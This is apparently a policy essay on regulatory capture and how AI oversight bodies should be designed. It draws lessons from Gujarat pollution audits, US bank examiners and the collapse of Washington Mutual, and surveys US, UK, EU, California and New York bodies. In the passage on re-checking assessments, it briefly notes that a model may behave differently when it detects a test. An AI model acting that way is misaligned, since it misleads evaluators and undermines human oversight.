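Engineering colleges that never audited these plants did the re-checks, measuring the same pollutants at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks of the auditor's visit. Under the ordinary rules, 29 per cent of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit. Many of the false readings fell just below that limit. For airborne particles, auditors reported 73 per cent of plants at between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, while the re-checks found only 19 per cent in that range.

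The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent, to roughly one reading in twenty. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement did not come simply from attracting more honest auditors.

Plants under the new rules also polluted less, with average emissions 0.21 standard deviations lower about six months after the last audits. The reduction came almost entirely from water pollution and from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. The board's penalties help explain this. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 per cent of cases where a reading exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent where the excess was small. Accurate reports seem to have changed plants' behaviour mainly where the plants expected punishment.

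The emissions estimate is less secure than the one for false reports. Part of it comes from a few extremely dirty plants under the ordinary rules, and it falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the most extreme readings are capped. Duflo and her colleagues think those readings are genuine because other samples from the same plants were also very high.

The experiment also cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant under the new rules got all of them. Two results offer hints. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, and auditors who had recently faced a re-check also became more accurate at plants under the ordinary rules, perhaps because they realised those audits might be checked too. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. Without re-checks, a plant could still bribe a randomly assigned auditor, and if plants chose their auditors,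 a reputation for leniency would still bring in business.

Gujarat adopted only part of the package. The board's leadership approved random assignment, fixed fees and re-checks in 2012, but the High Court did not give its approval until 2015, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). Software now assigns the auditors, so neither auditors nor regulators have any say in who audits a plant, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. But in 2019 the board's officials were still reviewing the reports instead of sending anyone to repeat the measurements. No official explained why, but 3ie suggests that the reason may have been a lack of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors.

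The 80 per cent reduction should therefore not be credited to random assignment and fixed fees alone. Two other Indian states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, considered versions of the reform but did not adopt them. They had no court-ordered audit system to build on, and any new rule would have been open to legal challenge.

### The same bank under two examiners

Most state-chartered American banks have both a state and a federal supervisor. The federal one is either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). A 1994 law led the state and federal supervisors to take turns examining many of these banks, at fixed intervals of 12 or 18 months. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) uses this rotation to compare the two. Because a bank's condition doesn't determine whose turn it is, federal examiners should not systematically arrive when the bank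 is in worse shape.

Federal examiners lowered banks' safety ratings almost twice as often as state examiners did, and state examiners partly reversed this by raising ratings more often. The gap was widest in ratings of management quality, where examiners have the most room for judgment. Banks also reported more bad loans and more capital to absorb losses under federal examiners. States with more lenient regulators had higher rates of bank failure, although this comparison is less reliable because it does not use the fixed rotation between federal and state examiners.

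State regulators were more lenient when local unemployment was high or when they lacked money and skilled staff. Agarwal and colleagues wrote in the 2012 working paper that capture by industry could explain some of the differences between states. The published version, *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), emphasises local economic conditions and regulators' resources, and finds no support for self-interest as an explanation, including the hope of later jobs in the industry. The study is good evidence that regulators were lenient, but the examiners may have been trying to protect local jobs, so it is poor evidence of capture.

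The state regulators' professional association, CSBS (2012), sent comments on the working paper to its four authors. Two of them then worked at Federal Reserve banks, a possible source of bias because the Federal Reserve's examiners looked tough in the comparison. However, none of the four worked at the FDIC, whose examiners also made about two-thirds of the downgrades at the banks they shared with the states.

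Rotating two examiners exposes leniency because their ratings can be compared, but it does not fully replace a second opinion. Before 1994, both supervisors could examine a bank in the same period. Agarwal and colleagues found that supervision became significantly more lenient once they alternated, which left the tougher supervisor absent half the time. An AI regulator that wants to compare two assessors would do better to have both test the same model before release than to alternate them between models.

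### Washington Mutual and the Office of Thrift Supervision

The closest parallel to a dominant AI developer is Washington Mutual, which collapsed in September 2008 in the largest bank failure in American history. It was a thrift, a type of savings bank that specialises in mortgages. Its main regulator was the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation had a secondary role as insurer. The OTS got its funding from fees on the firms it supervised, and Washington Mutual's fees made up 12 to 15 per cent of the agency's revenue.

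Thrifts could also leave the OTS by changing their charter, which gave them a new regulator and ended the fees they paid to the old one. Countrywide, a mortgage lender, showed that large firms would switch regulators when it moved to the OTS in 2007. Washington Mutual did not have to threaten to leave for the agency's managers to know how much fee income they would lose if it did.

*Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, a report by the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, found that between 2004 and 2008 the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) repeatedly identified serious problems with Washington Mutual's lending and asked the bank to correct them. The subcommittee investigated for 18 months, using subpoenaed emails and examination reports and more than two dozen interviews. The bank promised to fix the problems but didn't, and the OTS took no enforcement action until the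 bank began losing billions of dollars. In an email, the agency's director, John Reich, called the bank's chief executive "my largest constituent". The OTS also resisted and at times impeded the FDIC's attempts to examine the bank.

Unlike the Gujarat board, the OTS had the information it needed. Its examiners found the faults but their superiors failed to act, so better testing or more expert examiners would not have solved the problem. A second regulator with its own authority might have, which is probably why the OTS's resistance to the FDIC did so much harm.

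Reich told the senators that a run on the bank, not failures by him or other regulators, caused the collapse, according to the Los Angeles Times' *WaMu failed because of run on bank, former regulatory chief says*. Depositors did withdraw more than $16 billion in the bank's last days. But they had reason to be nervous after years of risky lending, so the run does not clear the regulators.

It is harder to say whether the fees explain the leniency. The Regulatory Review's *Report on Financial Crisis Singles Out the Office of Thrift Supervision* says Senate staff found that the agency had long promoted thrifts' interests, and calls this regulatory capture. The habit extended well beyond one client. IndyMac, a much smaller thrift that paid far less in fees, failed under the same agency two months before WaMu. The agency may have feared losing any of its thrifts, or its managers may have believed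 that house prices would hold. One examiner said colleagues mocked him as "the housing 'bubble' boy" for his gloomy predictions (the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators did little to halt reckless practices at WaMu*).

An AI regulator funded by fees could depend on one company even more heavily than the OTS did. If five developers paid in proportion to their spending on training, and the largest accounted for 40 per cent of that spending, its departure would deprive the regulator of 40 per cent of its fee income. That is nearly three times the share the OTS would have lost if Washington Mutual had left. The legislature could require the fee from any company that sells a frontier model in the country, wherever the company is based, so that a developer could avoid it only by stopping sales there. The legislature could also give the regulator a reserve to cover a disputed payment.

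### Later jobs in the industry

Patents offer unusually good data for studying how regulators' decisions relate to their later jobs, because each examiner makes many similar decisions and the patent office records them all. Tabakovic and Wollmann linked about a million American patent applications to the examiners who decided them and to the firms that later hired some of those examiners (*From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture*, 2018). Within each technical field, applications are assigned to examiners more or less at random, so an examiner cannot pick the easy ones from a favoured firm.

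Patent examiners granted between 12.6 and 17.6 per cent more patents to firms that later hired them. The lower figure comes from comparing how the same examiner treated different firms, which rules out the explanation that generous examiners get more job offers. Examiners were also more lenient to other firms in their future employer's postal district, where they might have hoped to work. The effect was stronger in years when firms were hiring.

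The extra patents also seem to have been worse. Later patents cited them 21 to 27 per cent less often, which suggests that the examiners had lowered their standards. Tabakovic and Wollmann stress that the pattern doesn't require an explicit bargain, since an examiner who avoids annoying a possible employer would also produce it.

DeHaan, Kedia, Koh and Rajgopal (2015) reached a different result for SEC lawyers. They traced the careers of 336 who had worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts, and found that law firms that defend companies against the SEC tended to hire the tougher ones. This finding concerns a lawyer's general record and doesn't show how the lawyer treated the clients of a particular future employer, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other.

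The difference may lie in how officials impress a prospective employer. A trial lawyer shows skill by winning against good opponents. A patent examiner who rejects a firm's applications shows toughness, but the firm's clients want patents. The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The good and bad of the revolving door depend on context* (2025) similarly notes that researchers' verdicts on revolving-door moves vary by agency.

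An AI testing centre would employ people in both positions. An engineer who finds a way round a model's safeguards demonstrates a skill that developers pay for, so the prospect of a job may encourage thorough testing. An official who decides whether the flaw should delay a release is more like the patent examiner, and would please a future employer by allowing the release to go ahead. It would therefore make sense to impose the longest cooling-off period on the officials who make these decisions, and a shorter one, or none, on the engineers who run the tests.

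This is an inference from two other professions, and even Tabakovic and Wollmann do not use their results to recommend a ban. They point out that such rules may deter talented people from joining the agency, and that the hope of a better job may make examiners work harder. Both concerns apply strongly to AI, where a developer can offer many times a government salary.

### What is known about AI companies

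Kevin Wei and three colleagues made an early attempt to map AI companies' influence in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). They interviewed 17 experts in AI policy, whose main worry was that capture would leave AI with no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that put some goals too far above others. The experts named these channels most often:

| Channel | Interviews that raised it (of 17) |
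|---|---|
| Setting the agenda, so that officials discuss some problems and neglect others | 15 |
| Advocacy, including lobbying | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Managing the information that officials receive | 9 |
| Companies' status, which makes officials defer to them | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

The counts show what informed people worried about, but not how often it happened or whether it changed a decision. Experts are also more likely to mention a visible channel, such as lobbying, than a private conversation about a future job. The interviews also had no equivalent of the Gujarat re-checks, which could show what officials would have done without the companies' influence.

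The political spending has since become much easier to see. OpenAI reported spending $260,000 on lobbying the US federal government in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a network of political committees that began with more than $100 million. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress, who had sponsored the state's RAISE Act on frontier AI safety. Meta also set up its own political committees.

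But AI companies disagree about regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. This is some evidence that rival developers may check each other, as suggested earlier. The evidence is limited, because a law that Anthropic supports could also benefit it commercially, and small developers, users and the wider public have no comparable budget.

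The effect of this money on a particular rule is difficult to trace. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that cut the maximum penalty for repeat violations from $30 million to $3 million. Technology companies had lobbied against the original bill, so their influence is plausible. But the governor may also have wanted to match California's law, or to avoid a fight with a federal government hostile to state regulation of AI. Researchers would need drafts, meeting records and the positions of the people involved to separate these explanations.

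Senior government figures have also begun to join AI companies. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, joined Anthropic in 2025. In October of that year Rishi Sunak, who had set up Britain's equivalent as prime minister, became an adviser to Microsoft and Anthropic. The British committee that reviews former ministers' jobs advised him not to lobby the government on the companies' behalf for two years after he left office. Neither move shows that the person had favoured the company while in government, and the two institutes have made far too few decisions for a comparison like Tabakovic and Wollmann's.

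For a testing body, developers' control over access to their models may matter more than who pays for the tests. METR, a non-profit group that evaluates frontier models, takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, so the conflict of interest in Gujarat does not arise in its usual form. Yet when METR published its results on OpenAI's o3 model in April 2025, it warned that it had tested the model in a relatively short time and with only simple tools around it. A developer can limit testers' findings by deciding when they get a model, for how long and with what information.

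OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems that the research institute Epoch AI built to measure AI systems. OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions, and many of the mathematicians who wrote them did not know about its role. Epoch disclosed the funding in December 2024, when OpenAI announced a high score on the test, and later acknowledged that it should have been more open. There is no public evidence that OpenAI trained its model on the problems, but outsiders could not rule it out, and that doubt made the score less useful.

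### Which rules the evidence supports

The evidence supports combining random assignment, payment from a common pool and independent re-checks. The case for secure funding is weaker, because no experiment has tested it and the only support comes from the history of one failed regulator and the finding that poorly resourced state bank examiners were more lenient.

The Gujarat rules would need changes to work for AI. A 20 per cent chance of a re-check deters an auditor who reports thousands of readings. But if an AI regulator received only three assessments a year, each with that chance of a re-check, it would re-check none of them in about half of all years. It should therefore re-check at least part of every major assessment. The fixed fee would also have to cover the real cost of the work, including computing power, or assessors would again save money by skipping tests.

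Random assignment works less well when there are few qualified assessors. With only three, each developer would soon know them all and could reward a lenient one with consulting work instead of the next audit. The statute would have to ban such work for some years before and after an assessment. In Gujarat, the colleges that did the re-checks could not audit the plants they re-checked, and those who re-check AI assessments need the same separation.

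Pollution is also much easier to measure. Two competent teams that sample the same chimney in the same week should get similar results, but teams that test the same AI model may disagree because one is better at drawing out a dangerous ability, or because the model behaves differently when it detects a test. A re-check can expose an assessor who invented or concealed a result, but it may miss an error that both assessors make. It also requires access that the developer cannot limit, which current voluntary US agreements do not guarantee.

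Someone also has to act on accurate findings. The dirtiest plants in Gujarat cut their pollution because the state pollution control board punished serious violations. The US Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), however, failed for years to act on its own examiners' warnings. An AI statute could require the regulator to respond publicly to every serious finding within a fixed time, and give a second agency the right to see the evidence and act on it.

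Some of these protections also give the government new ways to interfere. Whoever runs the pool can delay payment, and whoever keeps the list of approved assessors can drop a strict one. Gujarat's software chooses the auditor, but officials still decide who is on the list. The legislature could put the money in a dedicated fund and let assessors appeal to a court if they are removed.

None of these rules fixes the number of seats on a board. Gujarat had a rule on the size and qualifications of its audit teams, but more than a quarter of the readings were still false. This doesn't prove that size rules are useless for commissions, which are different from audit teams, but a commission would have received the same false readings whether it had five members or nine.

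## The AI oversight bodies that exist

Most of the public bodies that oversee frontier AI have no board, so a rule fixing the number of seats could not apply to them. They are offices inside a ministry, a state agency or the European Commission, and whoever runs the host organisation decides their size and who leads them. Two European bodies have set memberships, but both mainly give advice. In 2026, California's legislature dropped a proposed seven-member commission six days before the final votes.

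| Body | Legal basis | Who appoints | Fixed size | Removal protection | Funding | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US testing centre (CAISSI) | Executive decision | Executive branch | No board | None in statute | Yearly budget, $10 million | Commerce secretary or president |
| US Super Intelligence Force | Presidential decision | President | No | None | Unclear | President |
| EU AI Office | Commission decision, with powers from the AI Act | Commission | No board | Ordinary staff rules | EU budget | Commission (structure), EU legislature (powers) |
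| EU AI Board | AI Act | Member states | One seat per state | No grounds listed | EU and national budgets | EU legislature |
| EU scientific panel | AI Act and a Commission regulation | Commission | Up to 60, set by the Commission | Commission's rules | EU budget | Commission (size), EU legislature (tasks) |
| UK AI Security Institute | Ministerial decision | Ministry | No board | None in statute | Ministry's budget | Technology secretary |
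| California's IVO scheme | State statute | Governor, who picks the agency's head | No board | None | State budget | State legislature |
| New York's RAISE Act office | State statute | Financial services department | No board | None | Through the department | State legislature |

### The American testing centre

US commerce secretary Lutnick was able to give the testing centre a new purpose in 2025 because no law described the old one. He acted under Trump's direction, according to NIST (2025). The department's stated reason was that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" (quoted in ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*).

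The second renaming, in 2026, changed much less. Trump had begun calling AI "super intelligence" in September, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, and the centre adopted the phrase. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still describes the centre as industry's main contact in government. The centre is also supposed to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. It therefore looks for dangers in American models while helping to promote them, much as the Atomic Energy Commission did with reactors.

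The centre's leadership has been unstable. The White House removed a new director in April 2026, and his replacement resigned within a few months. The head of NIST has also been acting director since then, according to the Associated Press report *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), carried by ABC News. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

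The Associated Press also reports that the centre has stopped publishing its research, and that Congress began asking why in August, but the halt is not complete. NIST lists the centre's assessment of GLM-5.2, a model released on 16 June, and NIST's news page lists guidance on responding to incidents during training and evaluation, which the centre issued under its newest name. The recent model assessments on these pages cover only Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Publishing the faults of foreign models but not those of domestic ones would benefit American developers. Political pressure could explain the pattern, but so could confidentiality terms in the voluntary testing agreements.

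The White House seems to have been involved since the spring. Reuters, relaying a report by The Information, wrote in October that Lutnick had invited Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to co-manage the centre six months earlier. That would date the invitation to about April, when the new director lost his job. The three senior officials who were to move to the White House would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. The informal reporting line that the Associated Press described in November may be part of the same arrangement. All these accounts rest on anonymous officials.

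There is a reasonable case for bringing the centre closer to the president. A small technical office inside a trade department struggles to get attention, and its warnings may never reach him. Britain's experience offers some support for this, as its institute grew out of a 2023 taskforce whose chairman, the investor Ian Hogarth, reported directly to the prime minister and had an initial £100 million to spend.

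But the argument depends on whether the president wants to hear bad news. Hindustan Times reports that Trump has repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax", so staff who report to his aides have a reason to soften their findings before anyone asks them to. EU judges worried about the same kind of anticipatory obedience in the German data-protection case. By November, the centre had not gained a permanent director or a visibly larger budget from its new closeness to the White House.

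### Testing and coordination outside the centre

The administration has also given other agencies work on frontier models. In June 2026 Trump set up a voluntary framework under which the National Security Agency (NSA), the cybersecurity agency CISA and the Treasury are to develop a secret benchmark for deciding which models count as frontier. The NSA then evaluates new models against it and informs developers and researchers as it sees fit, according to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*. CAISI leads unclassified evaluations.

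Secrecy is reasonable for some of this work, because a detailed account of how a model helps with a cyberattack could help attackers. But secrecy also makes capture very hard to detect, because an outsider who can see neither the benchmark nor the results cannot tell whether the NSA treats two developers alike.

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, which is to coordinate the government's efforts to keep America ahead in AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with FTC chair Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The Force answers to the president and his chief of staff and coordinates the government's dealings with AI companies, consumer groups and others, according to Hindustan Times. Its work with companies overlaps with the testing centre's role as industry's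 main contact.

Ferguson is in an awkward position because he chairs the FTC, which can sue AI companies for deceiving consumers, and now also helps lead a body meant to keep those companies ahead. Before *Slaughter*, he would at least have served alongside commissioners whom the president could not dismiss at will.

Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal think tank, told the Associated Press that the appointments of Clayton and Michael frame model safety as a national security matter and neglect consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. The Force's membership supports his view, since neither man's main job concerns those subjects, although Ferguson's partly does.

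The White House has also left much of the oversight to the companies. In September several of them agreed with Trump to use independent auditors, but his administration has not said how it will monitor the agreement. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a non-profit that works on technology and civil rights, asked what role that left for government testing. This matters for capture because companies can limit or end a private evaluator's access.

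### Britain's institute

The UK's AI Security Institute has almost the same legal weakness as CAISI. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, no statute establishes it, and its access to unreleased models depends on developers' cooperation. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, changed its name from the AI Safety Institute and narrowed its work to exclude bias and freedom of speech, without a vote in Parliament.

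Even so, the institute has done better than its American counterpart. The Associated Press's comparison implies a budget of roughly $80 million a year. Both Conservative and Labour ministers have supported the institute's technical work, so actual independence, or at least capacity, can grow without legal protection. But this support is a political choice, and a technology secretary who disliked a finding could reassign the staff without a new law. It is hard to tell from the institute's good record so far how it would fare under a hostile minister.

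In November 2024 Kyle promised legislation that would make the institute an arm's-length body, meaning ministers would no longer direct its daily work. The government had not produced a bill on frontier AI by September 2026, when Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI law and a single regulator. The government does not have to follow the committee's recommendations.

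A single regulator could demand the access that developers now grant voluntarily. But a minister or a company that wanted to weaken oversight would then need to influence only one organisation. Britain could keep the institute as a separate testing body and give the regulator the power to act on its results. If the institute could publish without permission, it could expose a regulator that ignored a serious finding. The bank studies support this kind of overlap between public bodies.

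Statutory status would give the institute only limited protection in Britain, since a government with a majority can usually repeal the law. But the government would have to explain the repeal in public, which a minister can largely avoid when changing an office inside their own department.

### The European bodies

The EU's AI oversight bodies have a legal basis in the AI Act, but the AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. The Commission set up the office by decision in January 2024, before the Act took effect. The Act defines the AI Office as a function of the Commission, so a reference to the office legally means the Commission. The Commission could rename the office, split it or replace its head without amending the Act, and the Commission would keep the legal powers.

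This arrangement protects the Commission's powers better than it protects the people who use them. Under the Act, the Commission can demand documents from the developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. No American or British body has comparable legal authority over frontier models.

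The EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from national governments, which gives the office some independence from a country that wants to protect its own AI companies. The office is much less independent of the commissioners themselves, who also negotiate trade agreements and want a European AI industry. Some of its units support AI research and adoption, while others enforce the Act. American officials have pressed the Commission to be lenient with American technology companies, and a commissioner who wants a trade deal may be tempted to agree. Nothing in the Act lets the office's head refuse an instruction to be lenient in the way a protected agency commissioner could.

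The AI Board consists of one representative from each of the 27 member states, who serves for three years and may serve once more. The AI Office attends without a vote. Nobody can add seats without admitting new countries to the EU, and the rule of one seat per state works well because each government wants to keep its own seat and will reliably defend it. The rule does not prevent companies from gaining influence, since each government chooses its own representative and may choose one who will defend a national champion. In 2023, while the AI Act was under negotiation, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for the most general models, and France and Germany each had a promising developer to protect. Each government has only one vote in 27, but the board mostly advises, so the Commission can often act without its support.

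The scientific panel consists of outside experts, who can send the AI Office a formal alert when they suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The AI Act requires them to be independent of any AI provider, take no instructions from anyone and publish a declaration of their interests. No statutory conflict rules this strict apply to CAISI, which has no statute of its own.

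The Act leaves the panel's size to the Commission. In 2025, after consulting a committee of national representatives, the Commission set a maximum of 60 experts, serving renewable 24-month terms. The terms matter more than the size, because a Commission that disliked the panel's alerts could decline to renew its experts and replace the whole panel within two years. Experts who hope for a second term also have a reason not to annoy the Commission. Longer, non-renewable terms would remove that incentive, but would also keep experts whose knowledge has gone out of date.

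The conflict rules may also deprive the panel of some knowledge, because many of the people who best understand frontier models work for the companies that build them or own shares in those companies. The panel partly avoids this problem by drawing on universities and independent institutes, but academics also take industry grants and consulting work. A published declaration lets outsiders judge such ties.

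A 2026 law amending the AI Act shows how easily the EU can change what these bodies supervise. It took effect on 27 July, less than two years after the AI Act did, and postponed the main duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. In its November 2025 proposal for the law, the Commission also sought to move some supervision, mainly of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, from national authorities to the AI Office. That would spare the company from dealing with up to 27 national supervisors. It would also give the largest developers a single office to lobby, though that office would have more staff than most member states could afford.

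The postponement left every seat on the board and the panel in place, but it gave national authorities less law to enforce for over a year. Companies had lobbied for a delay, and they were probably right that some of the technical standards were not ready. Fixing the size of the board and the panel would not have changed the outcome.

### California's missing commission

California came closest to creating a statutory oversight body for frontier AI. Earlier versions of its law SB 813 would have put a commission in charge of independent verification organizations (IVOs), but the law now lets the state designate them. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) sets out the successive versions.

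| Version | Who would supervise the assessors | Rule on AI industry ties | Protection from removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | The elected attorney general | None for the attorney general | Not needed |
| January 2026 | A commission of eight | No AI jobs, and no AI shares except through funds | Removal only for cause |
| July 2026 | A commission of seven | Two seats for AI businesses | None stated |
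| Enacted, September 2026 | The Government Operations Agency | None for the agency | None |

The January text had the strongest written protections. The eight members would have served four-year terms, with a limit of two, and their appointers could have dismissed them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. But the governor would have chosen six of the eight, and a seventh was the director of emergency services, whom the governor also appoints. Only the eighth, the attorney general, would have been independent of the governor. The text did not stagger the terms, so most could have expired together and let a new governor appoint a majority at once.

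The conflict rules would have barred former members from working for an IVO for a year after leaving, but let them join a frontier developer the next day. Members would have received $100 per day of work, which suits retired people and academics but would have made it hard to recruit anyone who had to give up an industry job.

Technology trade groups, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (a digital rights group) and the Consumer Attorneys of California opposed this version, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). The trade group TechNet objected that the state would create a separate framework while the industry was still young.

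In June Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, replaced the eight-member commission with one of seven and dropped the protection from removal. One member would come from a larger business that develops or deploys AI and another from a smaller one. The governor would have appointed five members. Encode, an advocacy group, asked for the legislature to share the appointments so that no branch of government had undue influence. The senator agreed to give each chamber one appointment, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). The governor would still have appointed four members, a majority.

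The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could have the expertise to set standards for fields as different as healthcare and transport. This is true, but commissions also rely on staff and working groups, and the committee's analysis suggested adding both. The objection is therefore at least as strong an argument for a better-resourced commission as for no commission.

The commission was still in the bill when a committee passed it by 11 to 3 on 13 August. The sequence of texts and the dates in LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) indicate that the author's amendments removed the commission on 24 August and gave its remaining tasks to the Government Operations Agency. The Assembly passed the bill by 67 votes to 6 on 30 August. No senator voted against the final version, though seven had opposed the January one. The governor signed the bill on 9 September as Chapter 179.

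Neither the bill nor the statement from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, explains the change. Cost is a possible reason, since an appropriations committee briefly held the bill on its list of expensive measures, but that committee released it with the commission intact. The Chamber's opposition is another. Lawmakers may also have wanted to avoid duplication, because the bill already said that an e-safety commission would take over if another bill, AB 1709, created one. Industry influence is plausible but unproven. Looking for "intent and action" in Carpenter and Moss's sense would require the negotiators' correspondence.

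A companion bill, AB 1405 by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, was to set up a state register of AI auditors. For a time, SB 813 could take effect only if AB 1405 did, but lawmakers removed that condition in August, apparently on the 13th.

The enacted law gives the agency until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for designating IVOs and procedures for suspending them. The agency must convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. This is a sensible way to get expertise, and competitors may expose one another's self-serving arguments. But they could also agree on requirements that suit all of them, and the safety experts would have to oppose those requirements without a vote.

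The bill's 24 August text defined an IVO as having no financial, operational or management dependence on the company it assesses. Two days later, lawmakers dropped the word "financial" and allowed IVOs to accept payment from that company at market rates, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. A total ban on payment would have required a public fund or another source of money, which the bill did not provide. But a ban on result-based fees would not have helped much in Gujarat, where a plant could hire a different auditor the following year.

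Hiring an IVO is also voluntary. A developer may still want an audit, because the law makes it relevant but not conclusive evidence in a lawsuit. Companies therefore have a reason to seek a favourable report, and the state has no process for independently re-checking it.

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The governor would have appointed five members with the state senate's consent, and each chamber of the legislature would have named two. Some seats were reserved for experts in fields such as cybersecurity or chemical and biological weapons, and one was for the AI industry. The board would have approved the thresholds for deciding which models the law covered, so a governor who wanted to narrow the law's scope would have needed five votes on the board. Newsom objected mainly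 to the bill's focus on the largest models, not to the board.

A proposed board with fixed seats has twice failed before it was set up, without anyone having to pack it or dismiss its members. Studies of existing agencies also miss this kind of failure, because a board that lawmakers delete from a bill is not in their data.

### New York's office

New York created its AI oversight office by statute but gave it no board. The RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, places the office inside the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. The office will assess large frontier developers and report each year. The legislature's version of the bill had no such office. Governor Kathy Hochul added it in the same negotiations in which she weakened the bill by cutting its maximum penalty.

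The department has experience examining powerful companies and recovers its costs from the industries it supervises, which should make the office less dependent on yearly political fights over its budget. But the department has little experience testing AI models. Its superintendent is also appointed by the governor, with the state senate's consent. A governor who wanted the AI office to do little could choose someone who cared mainly about banks and leave the office with a handful of staff. This would comply with the statute as long as the annual report was published.

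Congress could also weaken state oversight bodies. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that a House draft from June 2026 would stop states from regulating the development of frontier models, but leave them some power over models already in use. A New York office that assesses how developers manage risk before release could then lose much of its work even if state law did not change.

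### What a statute would have changed in Washington

If Congress had given the American testing centre a legal purpose, a director with a fixed term, a board of five and a duty to publish its findings in 2023, the board's size would have been the least useful of these provisions, because nobody has changed the centre by adding or abolishing seats. A board could have helped if it chose the director, because the White House would then have had to replace three members before replacing the director. But *Slaughter* left open how the courts should treat a body without executive power, so it is unclear whether those members could have kept their jobs.

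A purpose set in law would have protected the centre more. If the law had said that the centre tests models for danger and that another office handles relations with the industry, Lutnick could not have combined the two jobs by announcement. He could still have told staff to spend most of their time on Chinese models, since agency heads ordinarily set priorities. Preventing that would require a law that makes the centre test every leading model, wherever its developer is based.

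The duty to publish looks like the most valuable rule. Congress had to ask in August why reports had stopped. A statute could have required the centre to publish a summary of each evaluation within, say, 60 days and send the classified parts to a congressional committee. Outsiders could then have seen a missed deadline without a leak. Developers might have refused to share models on those terms while access was voluntary, so the duty would work only alongside a legal power to demand access.

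Other changes would have been much harder to stop. A law can specify whom the director answers to, but it cannot prevent an aide from phoning him with instructions, though a duty to record them might discourage some. Congress can authorise a budget and then fail to provide the money. A president can also often make a body less important without restructuring it. No rule about the centre would have stopped Trump from giving the NSA its own testing role or creating the Super Intelligence Force alongside it.

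A 2023 statute could also have done harm if it had prescribed the tests in detail. Sayash Kapoor, who researches AI evaluations, told the Associated Press that older methods look only at an AI system's final answer. An agent that books the right flight would pass, even if it made a serious mistake along the way. Testers now need to examine each step, and a centre bound to the earlier method would have needed permission from Congress to do so.

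## Proposed AI oversight bodies

Members of Congress spent much of 2026 drafting the kind of statute that the American testing centre lacks, but none of their proposals had become law by early December. The two most detailed proposals would each give most of the work to a single official whom the commerce secretary appoints. Neither would create a board, so a rule fixing the number of board members would not apply. Outside Congress, some developers and officials prefer bodies closer to the industry, including one modelled on FINRA.

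### A testing centre with a statute

In June, Jay Obernolte, the Republican behind the smaller bill on the testing centre, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a House discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. The draft is more than 250 pages long, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, and also covers education, jobs and cybersecurity. It would require the commerce secretary to establish the centre, then called CAISI, within 60 days and to appoint a director within three months after that.

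A secretary could then no longer abolish the centre by announcement. The director would gain much less protection, because the clause on the post sets no term and no grounds for dismissal. A secretary could still replace a director who published an unwelcome finding.

The draft lists five purposes for the centre, including measuring and reducing national security risks from AI, keeping America ahead in AI research, and speeding up the secure adoption of AI. It would therefore make one body responsible for both promotion and safety, a combination Congress ended in nuclear regulation in 1974. A director who spent nearly the whole budget on adoption could claim to be following the statute. One listed duty is more useful because it requires the centre to evaluate American systems as well as foreign ones, so a director could not lawfully test only Chinese models.

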